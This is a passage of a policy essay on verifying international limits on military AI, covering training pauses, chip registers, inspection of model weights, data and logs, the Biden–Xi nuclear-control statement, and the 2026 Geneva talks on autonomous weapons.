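The drawback is that the pause would stop an industry's largest projects, whereas a test ban would have affected a few military programmes. It would also leave existing models in use, just as a test ban today would leave Avangard in service. Country A could continue its fine-tuning throughout, and its engineers might even do more of it because they could no longer wait for a better general model.

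Country B would benefit most from breaking a pause. If everyone else stopped at 10^26 FLOP for two years, its cluster could use 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train a single model in that time. A state that breaks a notice rule gains some surprise, but one that breaks a pause could gain a lead, so a pause needs much better verification.

Several companies, perhaps in different countries, could also split one run so that each stayed below the threshold. Daley treats this as a separate problem from hidden clusters. Inspectors might see every chip involved and still not realize that they were all working on the same run. Even a deal between the United States and China would need help from other states that host chips and cloud services.

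Inspectors would also have to find a forbidden training run before the developer finished it. Daley wants governments to decide in advance on penalties such as extra inspections or suspended access to the other side's market. President Trump's opposition to global AI regulation makes a negotiated pause unlikely for now.

### Counting chips and compute

New START's method of counting warheads regardless of what they contain carries over best to AI. To verify a limit on training compute, inspectors only have to establish how many chips there are and how their computing time was used.

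Country A's fine-tuning would not break such a limit. An owner of 100,000 chips who had explained 95% of their time could use the unexplained 5% to finish the army's whole job in less than two and a half hours. The limit would still affect the army, because it could not copy a larger model than companies were allowed to train.

A limit on AI clusters would do little to restrain a country whose cluster isn't counted. New START had the same weakness, because each government had an interest in leaving out whatever it expected to build next. AI negotiators should expect governments to have the same interest, and should settle the size of any military exemption before they negotiate the limit.

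Counting chips would leave fewer gaps than counting FLOP, because Country B's chips have to be made somewhere. A breach would show up as missing hardware at the next exchange of lists, which under MIRI's draft treaty would be at most 90 days away. This would work only if the governments jointly built a register that tracks chips from the factory onward.

### Chips as a bargaining counter

Controls on AI chips are already stricter than any that governments agreed for gliders. RAND wanted the United States, Russia and China to keep gliders from everyone else, whereas Washington uses chip controls against Beijing. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 20 November that NVIDIA's H200 was still the best chip that China could buy with a licence, according to AsiaOne. Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had taken steps to further restrict China's access to chips, including those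 that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres, a problem that controls on heat shields never had to address.

Chip controls could slow the growth of Country B's cluster if Country B had no chip industry. They would have almost no effect on Country A, which already has the model and needs only 64 chips.

Restrictions also give Washington something to trade. It might offer China better chips in return for monitoring. Each side would give up something different, as in the proposed exchange of glider limits for limits on missile defences. Bessent's remarks suggest why this would be difficult. He said China had ordered few H200s while it tried to develop its own chips, though he thought it was many years behind. If he is right about the orders, Washington would have to offer the chips it least wants to sell.

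### Weights, data and logs

The closest AI equivalents of a neutron count are to examine a model's weights, its training data or the records of its use.

Weights are the worst evidence, because they do not show who uses a general model. If Country A invited inspectors to compare the company's declared model with the one on sale, the two would match, because the army had changed only its own copy. A missile crew could deceive inspectors in a similar way by showing them a conventional missile and hiding a nuclear one, but it would need a second missile.

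The army's training examples would expose Country A, but only if inspectors knew that the training job existed. Checking data is therefore useful mainly when the owner has declared a specialised model, because the data would show whether the declared purpose was true.

Logs come closest to showing purpose because they record what people asked. A company can search the logs of its own service, which is how Anthropic found people working on weapons. Country A's officers would use their copy on a classified network, where the army would keep any logs. Country B would not let inspectors into the building.

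Neutron counting does not carry over to AI, and this is worst for a state that is telling the truth. A count could prove that a particular Dark Eagle was conventional, but a company has no way to prove that nobody will use its general model for war.

Acton's proposal to ban ambiguous intercontinental missiles also carries over poorly to AI. Every capable general model is ambiguous, so a similar ban would cover all of them. The Pentagon's change of models inside Maven became public only because people talked about it, which suggests that violations would be hard to detect.

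### The decision to use nuclear weapons

Governments could instead regulate what states do with AI. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

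The rule avoids most of the difficulties above. Neither government has to classify a model, open a data centre or reveal how many chips its army owns. The rule also covers every military cluster, because it applies to a decision wherever the computers are.

The 2024 statement is very narrow in scope, however. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes three areas where armed forces use AI or might use it around nuclear weapons: warning of an attack, choosing targets, and preparing information and advice for leaders. The statement restricts none of these. If an AI system wrongly reported an incoming nuclear missile and a president ordered retaliation, the president's government would still have kept its word, because a human would have made the decision.

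Glide weapons make this gap more worrying. An AI system that tracked a Dark Eagle would have no more evidence about its warhead than a human analyst has. It might still confidently label the warhead nuclear or conventional, and leaders would have only minutes to question the label. In 1983 a partly automated Soviet warning system falsely reported an American missile attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Su and colleagues warn that relying more on AI could increase both false positives and false negatives, and that there have been very few nuclear crises from which a system could learn.

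No outsider could verify the 2024 promise in advance. The only visible sign of a breach would be a nuclear launch, and even then other governments would not know who or what had ordered it. The best available substitute for verification is for states to explain their procedures. India has published its chain of command, in which only a political council can authorise nuclear use. The United States has described the approvals that its nuclear plans need. Foreign officials can ask specific questions about such descriptions, though they cannot confirm the answers. As of October 2025, Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had not taken a clear official position on AI in nuclear decisions, and no government had fully specified which steps people must control.

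A promise not to let a machine start a nuclear war may be worth having even without verification, because leaders have their own reasons to keep it and lose little by doing so. Verification matters more for a limit that one side badly wants to break.

The agreement that Bessent reported after the Shenzhen summit in November 2026 is harder to assess. According to AsiaOne, he said in the same interview that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first wording would cover a drone choosing which lorry to hit, but the second probably would not. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention military decisions. Neither side has explained how the agreement would work, as *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out in its headline.

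### Autonomous weapons

More governments have worked for longer on rules for autonomous weapons, which find, select and attack targets without human intervention. These talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols each restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The chair of the treaty's expert group told a United Nations meeting that the group had adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years of work. In November the treaty's 128 member states met in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiating binding rules.

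A majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but every member has a veto. On the opening day, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that Russia and the United States were expected to resist. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was then cut back. Magnus Løvold writes for Lex International, an organisation that follows the laws of war. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions had disappeared.

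The expert group will work on a text in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether to make it binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. The Swiss description is generous, since ten years of talks had already produced plenty of text without legal force. The obstacle was the veto, since the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

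Even a binding rule would be hard to check, because states disagree about what human control means. The Red Cross wants people to keep significant control over selecting and attacking targets, while the Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". Russia considers it inappropriate to discuss the forms and degrees of human involvement. American officials also avoid the phrase "human in the loop", because it suggests that somebody guides the weapon from launch to impact, which is seldom possible.

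A drone whose software lets it choose its own targets can have the same airframe, camera and explosive as one that waits for an operator's approval, and its owner could switch between the two modes before take-off. This resembles the warhead ambiguity of glide weapons, except that the crew changes a setting instead of a warhead. Investigators who recovered the drone might find a processor capable of choosing targets, but that would not prove that the drone had chosen its own target.

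Compliance with some rules would be easier to check from the evidence. A 2024 UN report on governments' views, which Su and colleagues summarise, says that people should be able to limit what types of target a weapon attacks, where it operates and how long its mission lasts. Battlefield observers can sometimes establish where a drone flew, how long it stayed in the air and what it hit. If a drone without a control cable found and attacked a moving vehicle under heavy radio jamming, it was probably steering itself at the end, though an operator might have picked the vehicle before losing contact.

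All of this evidence would come after an attack. Investigators might reach an answer in days if they had the wreckage, or in months if they needed the army's records, and in some cases they would never reach one. Unlike limits on compute, rules on conduct would cover what Country A and Country B did with their models in a war, but they would give no warning while either country was preparing.

Løvold concludes that states serious about rules for AI weapons will have to pursue them in another forum. A treaty negotiated elsewhere would not need Russian or American consent, but it would not bind either country unless it joined.
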